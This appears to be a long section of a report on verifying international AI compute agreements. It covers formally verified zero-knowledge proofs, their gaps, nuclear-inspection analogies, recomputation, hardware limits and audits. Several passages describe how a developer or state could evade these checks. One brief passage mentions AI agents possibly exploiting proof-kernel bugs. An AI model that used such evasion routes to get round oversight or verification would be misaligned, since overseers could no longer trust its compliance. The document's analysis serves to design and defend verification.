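A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks every step of a proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares it to a compiler that rejects faulty programs, because the kernel should reject an invalid argument no matter what tool produced it. A state could therefore accept a machine-checked proof written by its rival, or by its rival's AI, as long as it agrees with the formal statement and runs the kernel itself.

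*SP1 Lean* applies this method to SP1, the zkVM that Google used. It proves that, for each processor instruction, any values satisfying SP1's constraints give the right result. The flaws that Succinct repaired in SP1 during 2026 were in the parts that check proofs, so a theorem about instructions could not have ruled them out.

### Ironwood

Ironwood, the pool that replaced Orchard in July 2026, came with a machine-checked proof of more than 2,700 theorems, which took three teams more than a month. The number of theorems is a poor measure of how much the proof covers, because most theorems in a large project are steps toward a few final ones.

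zkSecurity had already produced a first version of such a proof for Orchard in its one-week audit. It modeled the whole circuit that checks a payment and compared it with Zcash's written specification. The firm considers this the audit's most significant result and says it gives "high confidence" in the circuit's soundness. The theorem to prove is that any witness satisfying the constraints describes a payment the specification allows. With the original Orchard circuit this would have been false, because a cheat could satisfy the constraints with the wrong key.

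However, someone had applied Lean to Orchard before Hornby found the flaw. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* describes six collections of Lean proofs, from the elliptic curves up to the reusable parts of the circuit. Lean's kernel had checked every theorem, although the project assumed some facts without proof, as axioms. The missing constraint still went unnoticed. A project like this can miss a flaw if none of its theorems concern the relevant rule, or if the model contains a rule that the real circuit lacks.

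One way to prevent the second mistake is to have software copy the constraints. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) presents a tool that extracts the constraints from circuits written in Halo2, the framework Zcash uses.

Even a perfect theorem about a circuit does not establish that the underlying proof system is sound or that the specification matches what users want. Payy lost $1.9 million because of a flaw in the proof system, even though its circuit was correct.

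### FlashProve

FlashProve's machine-checked proofs cover the protocol, which a circuit proof leaves out. They establish that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, but a user still has to trust the hash functions, among other things. Anthropic also published two programs that check FlashProve's cryptographic proofs, a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean. Pogorelec reports that Lean guarantees that the slow verifier accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem, and that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

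The C++ verifier has no such guarantee. It could contain a mistake like SP1's unchecked labels, and the comparison would reveal it only if someone had tested a malformed proof that triggers it. A regulator could also run the Lean verifier and treat any difference between the two results as a warning. Speed matters less to a regulator checking a few hundred replies than to a company's customers. The prover hasn't been machine-checked either, but a bug there can't make a false claim provable.

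According to *Sable*, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. The company could write the first 499 tokens of a 500-token reply with a different model, and a default proof for the last token would still be valid. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than being the model's top choice. The regulator who samples 459 replies would need this setting, and would have to find out whether that standard would let another model's replies pass. FlashProve also doesn't check *sampling*, the random choice among likely tokens, and it accepts a reply that the company cut short as a complete, shorter reply.

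The proof also applies to a slightly different model from the usual 16-bit one. FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic, and its top choice of token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At 6.8%, their outputs would first differ after about 15 tokens on average. A safety evaluator should therefore test the whole-number version.

Sable's own system proves a broader claim, covering every token of a reply, the sampling and the point where the reply stops. But its soundness proof was written by hand and has not been machine-checked, and the proofs the system produces are not zero knowledge. A regulator choosing today would have to trade the scope of the claim against how rigorously the soundness proof has been checked.

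AI can help translate a paper proof into Lean. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to formalize the main theorems behind another proof tool, which rest on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, found strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but doesn't consider this a substitute for thorough peer review.

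### How little "verified" can mean

ZKsync is a blockchain network whose verifier runs on Ethereum. Nethermind's *We Verified the Verifier* (2025) describes about two and a half months of work on this verifier using the proof assistant EasyCrypt. The team planned to prove five properties, including soundness, but ran short of time and proved only one, which it calls *honesty*, meaning that the verifier's code does exactly what its specification requires.

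Trying to prove that a verifier follows its specification is useful because it can expose checks missing from the code. Dusk's verifier, for example, skipped the comparison between the prover's values and trusted commitments. If the specification requires that comparison, the proof attempt will fail. But the proof can't catch a necessary check that is missing from the specification itself. In the toy example, the designers never wrote down the digit rule, so a verifier could follow its specification perfectly and still accept the false digit 94.

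Nethermind's article states what the team left unproved, but a regulator that saw only the title might think the whole system was safe. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A better practice is to label the status of each claim separately. Song (2026) does this in *FlashProve-Next*, an independent design for proofs about commercial AI services, which labels each claim as checked in Lean, proved on paper, measured, assumed or open.

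### When the formal statement differs from the treaty

Lean checks that an argument proves the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the treaty's drafters meant. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 38 of the 290 Lean files did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed they did, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed it.

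A formal statement can also look like the intended claim but mean something else. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) uses this subtraction to write a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the misleading version, 3 + 3 counts as a solution for every even number from 6 upward. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof because the statement as written is true.

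A compute limit could fail in the same way. If a drafter wrote the limit as 63 − F ≥ 0 in natural numbers, the statement would hold for every F, including 70. A state that helped draft the formal statement could plant such a mistake.

Simple tests catch this flaw. Karazoupis's version fails when tested on 20, since 3 + 3 is not 20. Each party to a treaty could write its own list of violations, and the drafters would have to prove in Lean that the formal statement excludes every one.

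Omissions from a formal statement are harder to notice. For the June training design, the statement might be that the declared steps used less than 10^25 FLOP. A developer that had secretly trained its starting weights could satisfy this statement and still break a treaty that limits the total compute used to develop a model. The drafters would have to decide whether to count earlier training, abandoned runs and later fine-tuning, which a diplomatic text might leave vague.

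A machine-checked guarantee also depends on the thresholds in the statement being proved. Song's design comes with 696 machine-checked declarations, but its default threshold lets a company skip just under half of the computation in every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and always pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song also excludes some "exotic" cheats from the guarantee. Song estimates that one of them could let a company avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt while the system counted only about 4% as wrong, though its effect on the quality of the replies is unknown. A state with years to prepare might be more willing to use such a trick than a company trying to save money.

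### From the model to the machine

Even if the formal statement is right, the program that runs may differ from the one the proof describes. People can now close much of this gap by proving theorems about the compiled code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

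In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that the unmodified machine code of the software library behind the messaging app Signal has the protocol's security properties, such as keeping old messages secret if someone later steals a key. No one had previously done this for a widely used cryptographic protocol.

Proofs of this kind would also defeat the compiler attack Tan and colleagues demonstrated. A proof about the compiled program doesn't depend on the compiler, so nobody could complete it for a program the compiler had mistranslated.

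The proof assistant's kernel can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two accounts of bugs in its kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a short spike in the discovery of kernel bugs, in Lean and other proof assistants, as AI models got better at finding them. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being told to, but a state that wanted its rival to accept a flawed verifier would have a reason to try to exploit one.

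The remedy has been to check each proof with several kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four extra ones. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory contains none. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

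This is partly circular, because the original kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler. A translation into the programming language Rust reduces the compiler risk, since both compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. Two states could each run several kernels on processors they trust and compare the answers. A hardware fault would then go unnoticed only if it affected both states' machines in the same way.

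### Assumptions that may be false

A soundness theorem for a cryptographic proof system always rests on assumptions about the cryptography. If one of those assumptions is false, the theorem is still logically valid but does not apply to the real system.

Many such theorems assume that the hash function in the Fiat–Shamir method behaves like a perfectly random one. Real hash functions don't, because they are fixed programs that anyone can run. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this to attack GKR, a well-known type of protocol. They designed a program that runs the protocol's own hash function and so can compute the verifier's questions. A prover can then convince the verifier of a false result for that program.

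The attack needs a program built for it, so it is less of a threat to a regulator who writes the program. *Sable* uses GKR for part of its work and assumes a perfectly random hash function, but it fixes the calculation in advance, so a prover can't substitute its own program. The June training design calls for more caution because the developer supplies the specification that the proof checker follows.

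Later in 2025, several groups refuted the strongest form of a conjecture behind many hash-based proofs. In these systems, the prover encodes its data with an error-correcting code, and the verifier checks random positions. If the code doubles the length of the data, the conjecture implied that each check roughly halves a cheating prover's chance of going undetected, so 100 checks would reduce it to about 2^−100. Under the best standard proven bound, each check multiplies that chance by at most about 0.71, so 100 checks would guarantee only that it is at most about 2^−50.

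The refutation undermined the most optimistic security figures but did not show how to forge a proof. A system that chose its number of checks from the conjecture may need up to twice as many. Sable already uses proven bounds. Its soundness error is 2^−103, which includes a factor of 2^−30 for a puzzle that the prover must solve on each attempt. Razzaq notes that FlashProve also belongs to the hash-based family, so a regulator should look up which bound its soundness theorem uses.

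### What rival states could inspect together

This work could prevent a large share of known flaws. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues involved under-constrained circuits, which a complete theorem about the circuit would rule out. Other flaws require other theorems:

| Flaw | Theorem that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| Missing digit rule, or the Orchard flaw | The constraints force the right result |
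| Values left out of the Fiat–Shamir hash | The protocol is sound with its hashing included, and the code follows it |
| SP1's unchecked labels | The verifier's code follows a sound protocol |
| Patches that exploit compiler bugs | The compiled program meets its specification |
| Undeclared training on another cluster | None, because the proof covers only declared computation |

A state can't prove that it has disclosed every flaw it knows of, but it can help prove that flaws of a certain kind don't exist. Once a theorem rules out a kind of flaw, it no longer matters whether a rival has been searching for one in secret.

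People still have to read the material the proofs rest on, but it is much shorter than the proofs. The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. If ten careful reviewers each read 200 lines a day, they could read those 26,000 lines in 13 working days, while the full proofs would take them about nine years, working every day.

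Each state could appoint half of the reviewers, and neither would have to reveal secrets, because the formal statement is about a public program. A state might still notice a gap between the statement and the treaty and keep quiet about it, but its rival would have far less text to search for the same gap and could read all of it.

Machine-checked proofs would also make repairs safer. StarkWare points out that when a change breaks a proof, Lean shows exactly where. An inspectorate could refuse any new version of the verifier until the old theorems hold for it, which would make it much harder to plant a flaw in an urgent repair.

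None of this exists yet for proofs of training. The designers would first need a working proof of the backward pass. They would then have to describe in Lean how a particular GPU rounds results and orders additions, and test that description against real chips. If the description were wrong, a proof built on it could pass every proof-checking kernel and still not apply to any real chip.

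## Checks that hold when the proof system fails

Until machine-checked theorems cover proofs of training, a verifier needs evidence that would remain valid even if every cryptographic proof it had accepted were false. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, because they may have to examine another state's weapons with equipment that state could have altered.

### Measuring a warhead with equipment nobody trusts

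Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their warheads. The host presents a sealed container, and the inspector wants to know that it holds a warhead and not a dummy. A radiation detector could tell the two apart, but its detailed readings would reveal the warhead's design. Engineers therefore put an *information barrier* between the detector and the inspector. The barrier is a small computer in a closed box that analyzes the readings and shows only a green or red light. MIRI's system overview mentions two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

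The inspector needs *authentication*, confidence that the light correctly indicates what is in the container. The host needs *certification*, confidence that the box is safe to use and leaks no secrets. Satisfying both is hard because whoever last had the box in private could have changed it. An inspector could have added a hidden transmitter. A host could have wired the box to show green every time, which would let the host cheat and still pass, just as a soundness flaw lets a prover get a false claim accepted.

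Random choice helps. Suppose the host builds ten identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes three of the others home to dismantle. The host gets away with cheating only if the inspector uses an altered box and takes home three unaltered ones:

| Boxes the host altered | Chance that the cheating works unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
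| 5 | 6% |
| 8 or more | 0% |

The host does best by altering two boxes, but the inspector then has a 53% chance of taking at least one of them home.

This assumes that dismantling a box will reveal every alteration, which may be false for modern chips. MIRI's overview describes a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

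A much simpler chip is easier to check. *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, which are big enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Its designers could hardly have planned to cheat a warhead inspection decades later, and both sides can buy old copies from many sellers.

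### A zero-knowledge test without a computer

In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed removing the computer from the measurement. The inspector chooses a reference warhead that is almost certainly genuine, such as one from a deployed missile. The host then sends neutrons through the reference and through the container, and detectors behind each object count how many get through at each point.

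These counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with some counts beforehand. It chooses them so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same agreed total, 1,000 in this made-up example:

| Detector | Host preloads | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Dummy adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,150 |
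| C | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. Neutron counts vary randomly, by about 32 for a count of 1,000, so the host gives the preloads the same kind of variation to keep the noise from revealing anything either.

A cheating host could preload detector B with 350 to suit the dummy. So, as in Ben's Sudoku game, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors before the inspector decides which set goes behind which object. If one set suits the dummy and the other suits the reference, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the inspector pairs them as the host hoped. With fresh detectors each round, the host's chance of passing all ten rounds is about 1 in 1,000.

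The proposed detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the secret is never stored on a chip. Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2016 on patterns of steel and aluminum cubes. The protocol still depends on the reference being genuine, because if the inspector picked a dummy, every matching dummy would pass.

### What carries over to data centers

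A verifier of AI claims also needs authentication, and a developer needs certification that its weights won't leak. Random selection works for hardware such as network taps, because an inspector can remove some without warning and take them to a laboratory. But it doesn't help against a soundness flaw, which is present in every copy of the verifier's software.

Old processors don't help with that either, since a 6502 that correctly ran a flawed verifier would accept the same false proofs. They are also too slow to monitor a data center. The 6502 in the Apple II ran at about a million cycles a second, while a fast data-center cable can carry 50 billion bytes a second.

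Only the idea behind the warhead protocol applies to AI. The protocol uses neutrons to measure an object directly, but no equally simple measurement shows which calculation a chip performed. The closest equivalent is to repeat the calculation somewhere secure and compare the results without showing either to the verifier.

### Recording traffic and repeating a sample

MIRI's design does this in four steps:

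1. Network taps fingerprint the traffic into and out of a group of chips. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. The prover keeps the data and calculates the same fingerprints itself, to make sure that the taps send out nothing else.
2. The verifier later picks some of the fingerprints at random. The prover sends the matching data into a guarded room with no outside network, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
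3. At least three computers in the room repeat it separately. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. If the computers agree, a very short result leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

Repeating a large model's work requires fast chips, which are too complex for either side to verify. The design therefore uses a simple device to control each fast chip. The device sends the chip the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed output, then compares that output with the chip's result. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed output. Both sides need to inspect only passive parts, such as an optical splitter made of two fused glass fibers.

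A soundness flaw can't affect this check, because the computers repeat the calculation itself and there are no constraints to leave out. On similar chips, repeating a reply takes about as much computing as producing it, while proving it with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much. If 3,000 random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the recorded work was false, however many chips there are.

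Recomputation can also expose a flaw in a proof system. Suppose a developer submits 10,000 proofs a year and forges 5% of them, and the verifier repeats 100 of the computations, chosen at random. The chance of missing every forged proof is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If a repeated computation gives a different result from the one in an accepted proof, either the repeat went wrong, which the parties can test by running it again, or the proof system has a soundness flaw. If only one of the 10,000 proofs were forged, the verifier would miss it 99% of the time.

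The repeat must match the original exactly, because a developer could hide other work in any differences that the verifier tolerates. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that ordinary software for running language models allows exact matches without slowing the model down, if the developer records details such as the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. Other hardware can reproduce the result by imitating the original chip's rounding in software. So far this imitation is a proof of concept that nobody has optimized for speed.

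A mismatch would not prove cheating, since chips sometimes corrupt numbers and the checking software might mishandle an unusual case. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms could destroy the agreement, but if it excuses too many, a prover can pass off cheating as error. MIRI's overview proposes testing the system to learn which errors are common and agreeing beforehand on stages of disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice, but it does not specify those stages.

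The room also puts secrets at greater risk than a zero-knowledge proof does, because a rival's computer handles the developer's weights and customer data. Even if every output were controlled, that computer could leak one bit each time it deliberately returned a wrong answer and blocked the result. The parties would have to agree on how many such failures to tolerate.

Cankaya, who wrote MIRI's overview, has since written that zero-knowledge proofs, its plan B, could be practical sooner than the overview suggested. Replacing the room with these proofs would make the system easier to run but remove a check that still works if the proof system has a soundness flaw. It would be safer to keep a few such rooms and use them to check a random sample of the claims that developers have already proved.

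### Limits built into the hardware

Chips could also count their own operations, or refuse to exceed a limit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each with an allowance that computation uses up. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion. Having so many blocks provides redundancy, but they are physically exposed across the chip.
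- A separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but everything depends on that one processor.
- The performance counters that chips already have. These cost least, but manufacturers built them for debugging, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them.

Nobody has a working prototype of the first two. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the feature.

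These limits would still hold if a zkVM had a flaw, but they depend on trusting the chip's designer, the factory, the firmware and the private keys that sign each reading. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss chips that report their own location, and warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its reports. A design flaw in a counter would affect every chip of that model and could take years to repair, because replacing chips is much slower than updating a program. Ansari thinks the aim should be hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, because no hardware can resist every attack by a state.

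Scher and Thiergart find a cruder limit promising, which is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Text uses little bandwidth, so a group can still serve customers over a slow connection, but large training runs need the groups to exchange far more data.

Suppose each group has 128 chips and a connection of 10 megabytes a second. Groups training the 100-billion-parameter model in the regulator's example must share about one update per parameter after each step. At one byte per update, sharing takes 10,000 seconds a step, so the run's million steps would take more than 300 years instead of 26 days. A group working alone, with each chip doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about six years to do 10^25 operations.

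The trusted base here is mostly cables, switches and the people who inspect them. However, researchers are developing training methods that exchange data less often, which could greatly shorten those 300 years. The parties would have to review the limit as these methods improve.

### What the chips could have done

Even a perfect forgery can't hide more computation than the prover's chips could have done. *If you can't trust then verify* compares AI chips to fissile material, since in both cases tracking one scarce resource accounts for most of the risk. If a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform up to 10^15 operations a second, and it runs them at 40% of that speed for 100 days, the total is

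10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

If it declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP, it has another 2.5 × 10^25 to explain, enough for two more runs of the same size. These figures depend on the assumed utilization:

| Utilization | Possible in 100 days | Left after a declared 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 4.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
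| 100% | 8.6 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |

Nobody trains large models at 100%, but a cautious verifier should assume that the developer can do somewhat better than it admits.

The developer can account for the rest of its chip-hours using what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. It keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier check the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In the example, the declared run, at 40% utilization, used 6.9 million of the 24 million chip-hours. Suppose the register lists another 14 million as spent serving customers, and the verifier confirms this with 300 random checks. The verifier can then be 95% confident that less than 1% of those hours, or 140,000, were spent on something else. About 3.1 million hours remain unexplained, enough for 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

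That is too little for a second run of 10^25 FLOP, but enough to have made the declared run 44% larger than the developer said. The unexplained hours matter much more than the sampling error, which is only 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A verifier would therefore gain more from accounting for idle chips and miscellaneous jobs than from sampling more of the customer work.

This count misses hidden chips, as proofs do. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that such chips can defeat almost any limit on AI research. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, because few companies make them and secret data centers may be hard to find. The count also can't distinguish permitted uses from prohibited ones, or show that a developer has found a way to train a better model with the same compute.

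Power readings can fill some of this gap by showing that chips the developer declared idle really were idle. Because the readings come from outside the chips, they are also harder to manipulate in some ways than reports from hardware in the suspect's own building, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. But a power meter alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

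Software that combines measurements of power use, network traffic and other signals has identified training with 95% accuracy in tests on cooperative users. Suppose it is 95% accurate on both training and other work, and it examines 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are prohibited training. It will flag nine or ten of those, along with about 50 permitted jobs. That is accurate enough for choosing which jobs to inspect, but not for accusing anyone. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works against users who try to disguise their jobs.

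### Six layers, and what they share

Baker's RAND study combines checks of this kind into six layers, any of which could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its activity | Untrusted suppliers, and insecure chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
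| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus repeated computations | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, cyber operations | Hard for third parties to check |

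None of the six layers requires a zero-knowledge proof, so a soundness flaw in one would not affect them. The last three are the closest to ready because they need no new technology. Baker expects that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

The study calls the layers "largely independent", and a great deal depends on whether they are. If three checks each miss 20% of violations and fail independently, the chance that all three miss a violation is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a failure that disables all three at once. If s is the chance of a shared failure, m is each check's chance of missing a violation and n is the number of checks, the chance that all of them miss it is

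s + (1 − s)m^n = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%

The shared failure makes an undetected violation about seven times as likely. As with repeating a flawed proof, more or better checks then help only a little:

| Change to the three checks | Chance that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| Add a fourth check that misses 20% | 5.2% |
| Improve every check so that it misses only 10% | 5.1% |
| Halve the chance of a shared failure | 3.3% |

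Shared failures are easy to create by accident. In Baker's scheme, the taps and the analog sensors each send their data to a small trusted cluster for analysis. If states built one cluster for both, anyone who compromised it would defeat two layers. The computers in MIRI's guarded room protect each other only if they come from different suppliers and have little code in common. Recomputation and cryptographic proofs would also fail together if both relied on the same hash function and it broke.

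The 0.8% figure understates the risk from a deliberate cheat, because it is the chance of missing a violation picked at random. A state that understood all three checks would look for the kind of violation that all of them tend to miss. The verifier therefore needs checks that miss different kinds of violation. A check that misses 40% of violations could be worth adding if it catches the ones the others miss.

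Under the same simple assumptions, a proof system is still a good layer of verification. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the prover knows of a soundness flaw, and that the proof otherwise catches every violation. If the verifier relies on the proof alone, a violation has a 10% chance of going undetected. Adding two independent checks that each miss 20% of violations lowers that chance to 0.1 × 0.2^2, or 0.4%. Even if the prover certainly knows of a flaw, the two checks keep the chance at 4%.

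The other layers reveal more secret information than a proof does. Daley argues that the evidence that reassures one state also gives it information it can exploit. Chip counts and outage records, for example, show how quickly a rival could mobilize its computers, and better AI analysis will later extract more from the same data. Fear of this could lead states to restrict access, which would increase doubts about compliance and prompt more demands for access.

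An agreement could reduce the problem by separating the collection of evidence from its inspection. Taps and meters would run all the time, and the prover would keep the underlying data in its own building. A small sample of that data would routinely be inspected in the guarded room, or a much larger one if the verifier's proof system had to stop. This would limit what a rival learned in ordinary times without leaving a gap in the record.

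### Whether to verify training at all

Some researchers would avoid the hardest part of the problem by verifying only *inference*, checking that chips run finished models and don't train new ones. MIRI's overview explains that this is easier because the taps can surround groups of a few hundred chips and record mostly text, whereas monitoring training would require them to surround a whole cluster or record the much heavier traffic inside it. Participants at the AViD workshop in May thought that current methods could prove which model was running, but that evidence about training was still a direction for future research.

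*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues for acting on this now. It lists several measures, any one of which would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before a new version of a model can leave. Another is to repeat enough of the outputs that almost no hidden data can get out. It guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around such measures, unless AI greatly speeds up their research. Governments could use that year to build better checks.

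The memory wipes look harder than this suggests. To show that a memory is empty, the verifier has to fill it with random data and then ask for pieces back. MIRI's overview estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group of chips and hours for their disks, so the wipes could not happen every few minutes without a faster method. The year is also a guess about future algorithms, and its condition is a serious one because AI already does a growing share of AI research.

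A deeper objection is that inference can be part of training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes running a model for customers from running it inside the company as one stage of a larger training program. For example, in reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks are inference. If these attempts take 90% of the compute, a program of 10^25 FLOP includes 9 × 10^24 FLOP of inference. A verifier that only confirmed that chips were running an approved model would count all of this inference as permitted, so the verifier would also have to check where the outputs went.

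The choice of check depends on what the parties have agreed to. If they have banned large training runs altogether, checking that chips do only inference is a reasonable first step, as long as the ban covers inference that feeds training. If they have agreed to a limit of 10^25 FLOP, training below it is legal, so the verifier has to measure how much took place. Applying the EU's threshold also requires this measurement.

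Unmonitored chips limit both approaches. If 0.1% of the world's AI compute is unmonitored, slowing training on the monitored chips more than 1,000-fold achieves little, because a cheat would do better to use the unmonitored ones.

### How accurate an audit could be

Companies could start with an ordinary audit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes one in which each company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs by purpose, and publishes the share of compute used for each purpose, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor verifies the shares. In one example, 64% of a company's compute goes to research that makes AI more capable, and 19% goes to serving customers. The log also records whether customers' conversations are later used for training, which partly answers Ord's objection.

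Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of this audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure to misreport. The audit is still a proposal, and no company has yet tried to cheat one.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen discuss capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of all its compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. This would weaken the slowdown but leave most of it in place.

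A fixed limit on each training run leaves less room for error, because the same percentage error hides more compute at a larger company. For the developer with 10,000 chips, 6% of the possible total over 100 days is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the 10^25 limit. For a developer with 100,000 chips, it is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to hide two complete runs at the limit. An auditor of the larger company would have to reduce the error to below 3% to rule out even one such run.
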